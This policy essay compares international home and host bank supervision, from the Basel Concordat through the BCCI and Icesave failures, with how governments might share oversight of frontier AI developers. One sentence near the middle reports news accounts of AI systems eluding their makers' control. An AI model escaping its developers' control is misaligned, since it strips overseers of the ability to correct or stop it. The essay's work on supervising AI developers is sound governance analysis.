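# Sharing oversight of multinational AI developers: the model of home and host bank supervisors

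## Home supervisors, host supervisors and the companies they share

When a bank operates in many countries, one public body, the home supervisor, oversees the whole banking group. It is usually based in the country of the bank's head office. In each of the other countries where the bank has offices, a host supervisor oversees the local operations. Since 1975, home and host supervisors have divided the work under common principles written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Switzerland. Large banks have still failed under those principles, and the committee has rewritten them more than once as a result.

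Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can build a model in one country and offer it in a hundred others, where it can also do harm. Governments have no settled arrangement for deciding which of them should examine the model on behalf of the rest. Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem for fifty years.

### What a supervisor does that a rule-writer does not

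A rule-writer sets one requirement for every bank. In the best-known example, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee called in 1988 for capital (roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) of at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted for risk.

A supervisor assesses whether each individual bank is safe. Suppose a bank holds 10% capital, comfortably above the minimum, but most of its new loans go to property developers and will go bad if property prices stop rising. The bank has broken no rule, but a supervisor can still ask the board why it expects prices to rise and, if it doubts the answer, tell the bank to slow its lending.

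The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) set out what supervisors should do. They are the nearest thing to a world minimum standard, and the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank use them when they assess a country. Under them, supervisors read a bank's regular reports and send examiners to the bank. They can demand information from any company in the wider group if it bears on the bank's risks, and they check the figures themselves or have outside experts do so. They also meet the bank's directors and challenge their assumptions. Banks must tell supervisors in advance of any substantive change in their business.

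Supervisors have powers to back up their questions. They can refuse a bank permission for a new activity or a takeover, stop payments to shareholders, replace managers and, in the extreme case, revoke the licence or recommend that another body revoke it. Under the Core Principles, supervisors should act early, before a bank falls below a legal minimum. Acting early takes judgement, and it gives officials a good deal of discretion over private companies.

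### One bank in three countries

If a bank has its head office in Toronto, a branch in Singapore and a subsidiary in Chile, Canada's supervisor is the home supervisor and the supervisors in Singapore and Chile are host supervisors.

The two foreign offices differ in legal status. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory colleges* (2026) defines a branch as an integral part of the parent bank, with no separate legal status. If the Singapore branch owes a depositor money, the Canadian bank owes it. A subsidiary is a separate company that the parent wholly or mostly owns. The Chilean subsidiary has its own capital and board and is legally responsible for its own debts, though a parent that let it fail would have to justify that decision to the group's other lenders.

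Suppose the whole group has $10 billion of capital. Toronto has lent $1 billion to one shipping company, the Singapore branch has lent the same company $0.8 billion and the Chilean subsidiary has lent it $0.7 billion. The Singapore supervisor sees $0.8 billion and the Chilean supervisor sees $0.7 billion. Only someone who adds up the loans across the whole group sees that it has lent $2.5 billion, a quarter of its capital, to a single borrower. Consolidated supervision means that the home supervisor does this for every kind of risk, across the whole group.

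Host supervisors are still needed. The Chilean supervisor knows the local market, can inspect the subsidiary at short notice, and has to protect Chilean depositors whether or not the group as a whole is sound.

### Herstatt, Ambrosiano and the Basel principles

The principles began with a bank failure that did much of its damage abroad. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currency, after the German business day had ended but while New York was still open. Banks that had paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day did not get the dollars it owed them in return. The New York interbank market, where banks lend to and pay one another, came to a standstill, and several other institutions nearly collapsed, according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*.

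At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up what became the Basel Committee. Its first product was a short paper, dated 26 September 1975, that supervisors came to call the Concordat. Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of papers for a conference in Perugia, reprints it. The Concordat's basic aim was to ensure that no foreign banking establishment escaped supervision. It left the solvency of branches (whether a bank's assets cover its debts) essentially to the home supervisor, since a branch cannot be solvent or insolvent apart from its parent. The host supervisor had primary responsibility for the solvency of subsidiaries. It also had primary responsibility for the liquidity of both branches and subsidiaries, meaning whether an office can pay what falls due today, because only a local authority could monitor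 it daily.

The committee acknowledged that it could not draw up clear-cut rules for every situation, and offered guidelines instead. It noted that bank secrecy laws often stopped a host from passing reports to the home supervisor. It also foresaw that a home supervisor might class a foreign office as a bank while the host did not, which could leave the office unsupervised. The text was not public until the committee's chairman released it in March 1981.

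Sixteen months later, in the summer of 1982, the collapse of Banco Ambrosiano, a large private bank in Milan, exposed a gap in supervision. The bank could not recover about $1.3 billion it had lent to foreign shell companies with ties to the Vatican Bank, according to Loterre's *Banco Ambrosiano*. Part of the group's business ran through a holding company in Luxembourg. When Italian officials planned their intervention that July, they decided to exclude the Luxembourg company and the other foreign affiliates, according to the Italian Chamber of Deputies' *Banco Ambrosiano*. *New bank plan*, a newspaper report of 7 August 1982, stated that seven banks would back a new Italian banking group without the overseas subsidiaries. It added that the Luxembourg company was in default on up to $500 million and that its British, Swiss and West German creditors were waiting to learn whether they would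 be repaid.

Watanabe, in *バーゼル銀行監督委員会を通じた銀行監督における国際協力の発展*, a Japanese history of the committee's work, treats the episode as proof that cooperation under the Concordat had not worked well enough, and as the reason for the revision that followed within a year. The timing supports this, but the revision's central idea, consolidated supervision, was older than the scandal. In June 1979, three years before the collapse, the president of the BIS wrote to supervisors on the governors' behalf, hoping that all their countries would adopt it. The two countries that most needed it were slow to do so. A European Commission note in the Ente Luigi Einaudi papers lists both Italy and Luxembourg among the member states that still had no provision for it around 1981. It is harder to say whether consolidated supervision would have exposed the loans in time, since a banker who hides loans behind shell companies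 hides them from the home supervisor too.

The revised Concordat, the Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), incorporated consolidated supervision on the ground that supervisors could not be satisfied that any bank was sound unless they could examine all of its business worldwide. It made the solvency of subsidiaries, until then mainly the host's concern, a joint responsibility of home and host supervisors. It also identified holding companies, which the 1975 paper had not mentioned, as a possible obstacle to supervision. If a holding company stood in the middle of a banking group, the home supervisor was to make sure that someone supervised it adequately, or else not allow the bank to operate it.

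The 1983 text also required supervision to be adequate, and set out what the home and host supervisors should do if the other's supervision was not. If the host's supervision was weak, the home supervisor should extend its own as far as practicable or discourage the bank from continuing to operate there. If the home supervisor was weak or absent, the host should discourage the bank from operating a local office, forbid it where the law allowed, or impose conditions on it.

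Principle 13 of the Core Principles now covers the relationship between home and host supervisors. It requires them to share information and cooperate, both routinely and in a crisis, and it requires hosts to hold the local operations of foreign banks to the same standards as domestic banks. The BIS text sets out the details in ten criteria. The home supervisor does most of the organising. It sets up a supervisory college, a standing group of the bank's supervisors, for any group with material business abroad. For the riskier and more important groups, it also prepares a framework for handling a cross-border crisis and a plan for winding the group up. It has a right of access to the bank's foreign offices, and tells the host before it visits. Home and host supervisors exchange their assessments of the parts of the bank they oversee. Each consults the other, where it can, before acting on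 information the other provided or taking action that affects the other's work.

None of this becomes law until a country enacts it. The 1983 text described its principles as "recommended guidelines of best practices" that members had undertaken to work towards, each according to its means. The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992), a firmer set of rules that followed the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, described the Concordat in the same terms. Members now go further, agreeing under the committee's charter to implement its standards in full for their internationally active banks, and since 2012 the committee has monitored whether they do. Domestic policymakers still hold political responsibility for the rules, as the BIS says of financial standards in general.

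Voluntary standards can spread widely. The 8% capital rule spread from the Basel Committee's members to virtually every country with internationally active banks. But the people who agreed the rule came from institutions that had legal power over their own banks, or whose governments were ready to grant it. For AI, that condition mostly does not hold yet.

### The same question for an AI developer

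Suppose a frontier developer, Company A, has its head office in the United States and trains its models there. It also has a subsidiary in Dublin and a research office in London. A quarter of its users are in the US, a quarter in the European Union, 5% in the United Kingdom, 20% in India and the rest elsewhere. The US receives 80% of the economic gain from its releases, the EU 10% and everyone else 10%.

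By analogy with banking, a US body would be the home authority and the others would be host authorities. The analogy is imperfect, because a bank with a fifth of its depositors in one country will normally have a licensed office there, with staff and money that the host authority can reach. Company A has no office in India. It provides its model over the internet, so an Indian official would have no local premises to inspect.

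Three public bodies come closest to being AI supervisors. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it takes part in the government's scheme for testing them before release, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require this. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. Only the EU office has legal powers behind it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model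 itself, require changes and fine the developer.

The American scheme is voluntary. The government completed it in August 2026 and had still not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. For Company A, this reverses the pattern in banking, where the home supervisor sees the most and can do the most. The body in the company's home country depends on the company's consent, and a host supervisor has the strongest formal powers.

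In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise these companies. Wills takes the idea from banking and reduces it to two elements, officials' access to information that is not public and their discretion over what to do about it. Fixed rules suit frontier AI badly, in Wills's view, because the technology changes faster than legislators can write them. A supervisor can monitor and learn for now, and become stricter if the danger turns out to be real.

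In Wills's design, a statute would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would first submit regular reports on safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then request more information about a system that worried them and sit in on internal meetings. At the start, they might do little more than share good safety practice between companies. Later, if they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also see internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work before or without release, which outsiders have little chance of observing.

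Wills concedes that supervision carries several risks. Companies can pay far more than governments, so supervisors may lack expertise or grow too deferential to the firms they oversee. Officials can use their discretion arbitrarily, and firms may not know how to comply. The supervisor's files would be a target for hackers. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would do, where the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials such discretion, and where supervision could achieve that aim. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

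The last part of that test seems the most open to doubt. Bank supervisors work from balance sheets and from ratios their profession has argued over for decades, but there is no agreed equivalent for measuring the danger of an AI model. That weakens any claim that AI supervisors would know when to step in. It also weakens the case for fixed rules, because legislators cannot write good ones about a danger they cannot measure. Wills calls many of the gravest risks speculative, but that description is now somewhat dated. ABC News notes that by September 2026, reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control had led President Trump to ask the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The argument for giving officials a right to inspect AI developers is stronger than it was, but it is less clear how much power they should have to stop what they find.

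Wills writes as if there were one government and does not discuss how countries would share the work of supervision. An American statute of this kind could bind Company A where it trains its models, and American supervisors could read its files and delay its releases. The three-quarters of its users who live elsewhere would depend on those supervisors to look for dangers to them as well, and to report any they found.

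## Deciding which country's authority is the home authority

Every later step in sharing supervision depends on one authority that can see the whole company. For most banks the choice of home authority is obvious, because their registration, head office and most of their business are in the same country. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had these in different countries, and from its founding in 1972 until its closure in 1991 no supervisor took responsibility for the whole bank.

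### BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the BCCI group and ran it from London. Its first bank, BCCI SA, was registered in Luxembourg. The group added a Luxembourg holding company above BCCI SA in 1974 and a second main bank, BCCI Overseas, in the Cayman Islands in 1975. These dates come from *Three Rivers District Council v. Bank of England* (2001), a House of Lords judgment in a lawsuit by depositors against the Bank of England. When the House of Commons (1992) debated the collapse, Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, counted 47 branches of the Luxembourg bank, 63 branches of the Cayman bank and 255 offices of other subsidiaries and affiliates. The group did little business in either Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands.

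Each supervisor had a reason to treat BCCI as another supervisor's responsibility, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the report on the bank that Senators John Kerry and Hank Brown wrote for the US Senate in 1992. The holding company and one of the banks were registered in Luxembourg but did their business elsewhere. The Cayman authorities hardly supervised the banks they licensed. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, considered BCCI a foreign bank. The group also split its audit between two firms, one for each main bank, until Price Waterhouse took over the whole audit in 1987. Abedi designed this structure specifically to evade regulation, according to the report's summary, *The BCCI Affair*.

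The Banking Act 1979 used a bank's principal place of business as the test of its home. If that was abroad, the Bank of England could accept a foreign supervisor's word about the bank's management. In June 1980 it refused to recognise BCCI SA as a full bank but licensed it to take deposits, relying on Luxembourg's supervision. But BCCI SA's principal place of business was by then in the United Kingdom, as Lord Hope noted in the House of Lords. Depositors alleged that the Bank of England's officials knew they were breaking the law. The Lords let that claim go to trial without deciding it, and the claimants abandoned it in 2005.

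In 1985 Luxembourg's supervisors suggested that the Bank of England make BCCI set up a separate British company, so that the Bank could take over as lead regulator. The Bank discouraged the idea, and Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later told a parliamentary committee, "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate." That December the Bank's examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices, and one of them reported that "the real head office is located on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street". The same official proposed offering BCCI a better legal status in Britain if it moved its central management out of the building. *The Regulators* quotes both remarks, the second from the official inquiry that Lord Justice Bingham completed in July 1992.

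Luxembourg then pressed for a college of supervisors. Its own supervisors said that 98% of BCCI's activities fell outside their jurisdiction, and they had no right even to see the group's records in London. They and the British regarded a college as second best to a single supervisor for the whole group. Supervisors from Britain, Luxembourg, Spain and Switzerland were the first members, and others joined later.

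The college first met in April 1988, with four BCCI officials and three Price Waterhouse partners attending. The supervisors heard about very large loans to a few borrowers, including shareholders of the company that owned First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. Bingham found that they did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. They discussed inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States. Swaleh Naqvi, Abedi's deputy, objected that a larger college would be unmanageable and said he would prefer one supervisor for the whole group. A year later Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not paying interest. Neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England asked for any specific action, and the auditors signed the accounts.

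In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank let BCCI stay open. The government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family was a major shareholder and depositor, promised to cover the losses, and BCCI moved its headquarters and records to Abu Dhabi, out of reach of British investigators. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank's governor, told MPs that the evidence at that point showed individual acts of fraud but not a fraudulent system. Two months later Luxembourg gave BCCI notice to leave the country within 12 to 15 months. The supervisors were still discussing a plan to split the group into three banks when Price Waterhouse delivered a full account of the fraud on 24 June 1991. The supervisors closed BCCI on 5 July. By then a New York prosecutor, Robert Morgenthau, was close to indicting BCCI, and *The Regulators* credits his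 investigation, more than any supervisor, with forcing the decision.

The British government did not accept that better supervision would have saved the depositors. John Major, the prime minister, blamed "a gigantic and monstrous criminal fraud" and expected most of them to get back about 75% of their money, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major’s Comments on BCCI* (1993). Nelson told the House of Commons that the college and the single auditor had helped to expose the fraud. The government's view has some merit, because BCCI's managers lied to everyone and a home supervisor would have had to see through the same lies.

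But the college already knew about the loans in 1988. It lacked a member with the duty to follow them up across the whole group and the power to make BCCI change. Bingham would only speculate about what might have happened, but thought the Bank of England could have prevented part of the fraud, or exposed it much earlier, by making a different structure a condition of BCCI's licence. Bingham thought the most important lesson was that governments should outlaw group structures that hide a bank's business from its supervisors. Bingham also wanted European law to require every bank to have its head office in the country where it is incorporated. The EU adopted that rule in 1995.

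### The 1992 minimum standards

In July 1992, just over a year after the closure, the Basel Committee responded by publishing four minimum standards that its members expected one another to observe. Host supervisors were to apply them when a foreign bank wanted to open an office.

1. A home supervisor that is capable of the job should supervise every international bank and banking group on a consolidated basis. It should receive information on the group's worldwide business and satisfy itself, by inspection or otherwise, that the information is reliable. It should be able to stop the group from adopting structures that hinder supervision, and from opening offices in particular countries.
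2. A bank that wants to open an office abroad needs the consent of both the home and the host supervisor.
3. Home supervisors should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. If a host finds that a bank does not meet these standards, it can impose restrictions or refuse to let the bank in.

In the fourth standard, the committee told hosts to assess the home supervisor by looking at its legal powers, its administrative practice and their own past dealings with it. If the home supervisor fell short, the host was to consider whether it was actively working to improve. If it was not, the host should either keep the bank out or admit it under restrictions and supervise its local offices as if they stood alone. A host that admitted a bank on those terms could no longer argue, as the Bank of England had, that the real supervisor was abroad. *Proposed Criteria for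 Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, a checklist that survives among Hong Kong's official papers, turns the standard into questions, such as whether the home supervisor has legal power to collect information on the whole group and pass it to hosts.

Another passage closely fits BCCI's history. Before consenting to a new office, each supervisor should check whether the usual division of work makes sense, given where the bank's managers are actually based. A supervisor that thinks it does not must start talks about who should lead. If it does nothing, the others may assume that it accepts the usual division. All the supervisors should check again whenever the group's business or structure changes significantly.

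*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an American law journal article, argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation, because they would be hard to implement and left gaps that banks could use. A 1991 United States law already barred foreign banks without consolidated home supervision, but *The Regulators* pointed out that a bank from a country with lax supervision could still meet that condition. The Basle Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) records that the committee had to set up a working group with offshore supervisors to deal with problems in applying the standards, which it has since replaced. Still, the host's right to examine how well the home supervisor did its job was a real change, since it gave countries that wanted their banks to expand a reason to supervise them properly.

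### Five tests of home for Company A

There is no agreed test for deciding which country is an AI developer's home. The banking cases suggest two possibilities, where the company is incorporated and where it has its head office. For an AI developer, the test could also be where it trains its models, where it holds their weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work), or where its managers decide whether to release a model.

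Suppose that Company A's parent company is registered in Delaware, has its head office in San Francisco, and trains its models in Texas. The table shows the result of each test and how the company could change that result.

| Test | Company A today | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Delaware | The owners put a new parent company in Cayman above the old one |
| Head office | San Francisco | Senior managers gradually move to the London office |
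| Place of training | Texas | The company rents a data centre in the Gulf for its next model |
| Place where it holds the weights | Texas, with copies on servers in Ireland | It adds copies wherever it has many users |
| Place where it decides on release | San Francisco | It lets the Dublin subsidiary decide on releases in Europe |

Today four of the tests point to the United States alone, and the fifth points mostly there. The tests could quickly begin to point to different countries. If the first three changes in the table happened together, Company A would have a Cayman registration, London managers and a model trained in the Gulf. Each government could then truthfully say that the main part of the company was somewhere else.

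The place of incorporation is the easiest to change and shows the least about where the work happens, though it determines which country's courts can most easily give the parent company orders. The place of training is a better test of home, because a large data centre is difficult to hide or move, and officials there could learn of a dangerous model before anyone has used it. But a developer can rent computing power in several countries at once, and inspectors at a data centre would see machines and electricity bills rather than the company's safety tests or the arguments over them. The location of the model's weights matters for preventing theft, but it is a poor test of home because the company can copy them in an afternoon.

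That leaves the head office and the place where release decisions are made, which will usually be the same building. The most useful questions a supervisor can ask are why the company thinks a model is safe enough to use, who disagreed, and what would make it stop. These are questions about judgement, and the people who can answer them are those who make the decisions. Company A's home authority should therefore be in the country where its senior managers decide on training and release. That country should require the parent company to be incorporated there, as Bingham recommended for banks. The authorities in countries that hold data centres or copies of the weights would be host authorities, with a particular interest in security.

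This test is weak when managers in three countries make a decision on a video call, because the company can record any city it likes in the minutes. BCCI's examiners did not face this problem when they counted the floors in Leadenhall Street. The authorities would need to check who has the power to overrule whom, and check again after every reorganisation. The test also has to cover the decision to start using a model inside the company, because a model that Company A uses only for its own research may never come up for a release decision.

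### The EU's rule for data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has had a test of this kind since 2018. A company that handles personal data in several member states deals mainly with a lead authority, which is the authority in the country of its "main establishment". That is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses the data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead. A company with no office in the EU has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it.

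OpenAI has operated in the EU both with and without a lead data protection authority. In March 2023, when it had no EU establishment, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and age checks. In February 2024 its new Dublin subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, and the Irish Data Protection Commission became its lead authority. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million for conduct before that change and sent the file to the Irish commission to deal with any of it that had continued.

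A company can therefore choose its lead authority by deciding where to put an office, provided the office is real. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, tightened that condition in a February 2024 opinion. Under the opinion, a central office in the EU counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about data itself. If managers in San Francisco make them, there is no lead authority. Company A's Dublin subsidiary would have to show that it does more than carry out instructions.

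The main criticism of the rule is that Ireland, where many of the largest American technology companies have their European offices, has enforced the law slowly. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to the Irish commission were still unresolved. The commission denied that it was inactive, pointing to the many complaints it had settled without a formal decision. It has since imposed some of the largest fines under the law, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025.

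The fines are a weaker defence than they seem. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta in the 2023 case and imposed one because the board told it to. In an earlier case it proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, and the board's intervention raised this to €225 million. Both cases suggest that a lead authority can work tolerably well if other authorities can overrule it. They could do so only because they all apply the same statute and the board's votes bind them. No such body has authority over both the United States and the EU. The EU itself gave oversight of frontier AI to the Commission instead of a national authority.

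### Whether the United States has a home authority

A country can be home to a company without having a home authority for it. The first Basel standard is a fair test of whether the United States has such an authority for Company A. Under that standard, some public body should receive reliable information about the whole company, and be able to restrict its expansion abroad and prevent corporate structures that hide that information.

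Bowen and Lölfing point out in *Patchwork vs Framework* that Congress has passed no general law on AI. The main federal instrument is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release so that officials can check for cybersecurity and national security risks. The order rules out compulsory licensing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In the order's opening section, Trump attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

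The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers. They use a classified test of cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Because the test is classified and the scheme is unpublished, a foreign authority could not work out whether the scheme covers Company A's next model. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the scheme allows developers to share their models with other governments. If it does not, the United States could not usefully take part in a college.

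Observers disagree about how voluntary the scheme is. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, and HSF Kramer warns that any developer who stays out now runs a similar risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The practical advice for Company A would be to cooperate. Such pressure can get officials an early look at a model, but it does not give them a standing right to the company's internal records or a duty to examine risks beyond those that already worry them.

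The Commerce Department's testing unit relies on agreements with individual companies, whereas a bank cannot postpone supervision by declining to sign an agreement. The unit's predecessor signed the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, for access to major models before and after release. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to sign up, while OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models.

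In September six companies, including Meta, signed a White House accord on safety. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. All four measures would be familiar to a bank supervisor, who would also expect to read the reports. The accord sends them to the company's own board and gives the signatories no new legal duties.

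The binding duties come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. If Company A is that large, it must publish a safety framework every year and a report with each new frontier model. It must also send the state's emergency services office quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk that cover internal deployment. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

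New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and will require large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The act puts its new oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, so some of the first American officials with a legal mandate to watch AI developers will work alongside bank examiners. Neither state can delay a release on safety grounds under these laws.

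It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). He also asked for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, but Congress can, and members of both parties have drafted bills. A House draft of June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on developers, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The difference matters to foreign governments because the Senate version could create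 a home authority, while a bill that only suspended state laws would remove the few reporting duties that now exist.

Measured against the Basel standard, the United States lacks the basic powers of a home supervisor but has one that most would use only as a last resort. It has shown that it can use export controls to restrict a developer's business abroad, and the same controls might stop Company A from moving its weights to a country with laxer rules. But no American body has a general right to information about the whole company, or the job of checking it. Several bodies could share that job, since the Basel Committee treats all of a country's responsible supervisors as one authority. At present, if the EU AI Office asked Washington how Company A uses its most advanced model internally, the Commerce Department might have test results, the security agencies a classified cyber score, and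 California a quarterly risk assessment. No official would have a duty to combine them, or the legal power to ask Company A for what was missing.

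## Dividing duties between home and host

Once a home authority is chosen, it still needs to know which duties belong to it and which belong to the hosts. For banks, the division depends mostly on whether the foreign office is a branch of the parent bank or a separate subsidiary. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, this distinction determined which country's deposit insurance was responsible for more than 400,000 savers in Britain and the Netherlands.

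### Branches, subsidiaries and the European rules

The supervisors of an international bank have to divide responsibility for its solvency, its liquidity and its conduct towards customers. Governments also have to decide which country's deposit insurance covers each office. Deposit insurance is a fund that repays savers up to a limit if their bank fails. The table shows how the rules of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) divided these duties in 2008.

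| Duty | Branch | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency | Home supervisor | Host supervisor, while the home supervisor watches the whole group |
| Liquidity | Host supervisor, in cooperation with the home supervisor | Host supervisor |
| Conduct towards customers | Mostly the host supervisor | Host supervisor |
| Deposit insurance | Home country's scheme, with an optional top-up from the host's | Host country's scheme |

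This followed the Basel principles fairly closely on solvency and liquidity, but deposit insurance was a European addition. A bank with a licence in one EEA country could open branches in all the others without a second licence, and its home supervisor monitored their solvency. A 1994 directive therefore made the home country's deposit insurance scheme cover those branches' depositors too. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), which settled the Icelandic case, quotes the directive's reason, which was that supervising a branch's solvency and insuring its deposits are linked. This is sensible because a country that supervises its banks badly then has to pay for the result, but it works only if that country has the money.

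The United States was more cautious. Since 1991, it has generally required foreign banks that want small retail deposits to accept them through a subsidiary with US deposit insurance.

### Icesave

Around the end of 2005, rating agencies criticised Iceland's three big banks for lending far more than they held in deposits. Iceland had too few savers to close the gap, so the banks sought deposits abroad. In October 2006 Landsbanki's London branch launched Icesave, an online savings account that topped British tables of the best interest rates for most of 2007.

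Landsbanki chose a branch rather than a subsidiary because it could then move the savers' money freely around the group, according to the Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of the Icelandic parliament's inquiry into the collapse. British rules limited how much a subsidiary could lend to its parent. Landsbanki already owned a British subsidiary, Heritable Bank, whose staff ran the Icesave accounts from day to day. The same staff therefore served two groups of British savers, one covered by Icelandic deposit insurance and the other by British.

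Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority (FME) was responsible for Landsbanki's British branch. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible for the branch's liquidity and could intervene in how it marketed Icesave. But the FSA had handed its most useful duty, overseeing liquidity, back to the FME. It had granted Landsbanki a concession, due to last until 2011, that left the branch's liquidity to the parent bank under the FME's supervision.

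Between February and April 2008, after a series of articles in the British press raised concerns, savers withdrew almost £1 billion from Icesave, about a fifth of its deposits. The FSA ended the concession on 29 May and told the branch to keep a reserve at the Bank of England equal to 5% of its instant-access deposits, or about £110 million. It did not stop the branch from sending money to Iceland. On the same day, Landsbanki began taking deposits at a second Icesave branch, in Amsterdam. Some 125,000 Dutch savers deposited about €1.7 billion there in just over four months.

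In July the FSA asked Landsbanki to move its British Icesave accounts into a subsidiary, Heritable, by the end of the year and to keep them below £5 billion until then. The FSA insisted that Heritable receive enough good assets to match the deposits, but Landsbanki wanted an exemption that would let Heritable lend the money back to it. When the FSA refused, Landsbanki proposed that Iceland's central bank take Heritable's money and lend the same amount to Landsbanki. Sturla Pálsson, a director at the central bank, later testified that Landsbanki's chief executive had admitted that British officials would not accept Landsbanki's loans as backing for Icesave.

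In September Landsbanki offered to transfer a tenth of its assets a year to Heritable. The FSA rejected this because Heritable would for a time have owed savers more than it could cover. By then the FSA was also demanding a reserve of 20% and an end to advertising. It acknowledged in writing that it was not requiring Landsbanki to create a subsidiary, but it used its legal power over a branch's liquidity to press for that change.

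Icelandic officials had good reason to help, because a subsidiary would have shifted the cost of deposit insurance to Britain. On 7 July one of them told colleagues that the state could not back the guarantees without risking bankruptcy. The FME also wanted the transfer, but in the last weeks before the collapse this home supervisor spent some of its time defending the bank against the FSA, the host supervisor. It doubted that the £5 billion cap was lawful, and on 19 September it complained that the FSA was not consulting it.

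Iceland's deposit guarantee fund was far too small to cover the deposits it guaranteed. By law it had to hold at least 1% of the previous year's average guaranteed deposits, but deposits were growing much faster than that rule allowed for. The Special Investigation Commission's *The Depositors’ and Investors’ Guarantee Fund and Deposit Guarantees in general* puts the fund's assets at 13 billion krónur at the end of September 2008, less than 2% of the roughly 722 billion it guaranteed. The fund also counted 6 billion krónur in letters of guarantee from the banks, which became almost worthless when the banks failed. The government could not easily make up the difference, since the three banks' assets were nine times the country's annual output by the end of 2007, according to the Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010).

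On 3 October the FSA issued a notice that in practice froze the London branch's assets. Savers lost access to both Icesave websites on 6 October, and the FME took control of Landsbanki the next day. On 8 October the British government formally froze Landsbanki's assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. At first the order also covered money connected with Landsbanki that the FME and Iceland's central bank held in Britain. The order stayed in force until June 2009 and caused lasting anger in Iceland. It cannot have led to Landsbanki's failure, which came a day before the order.

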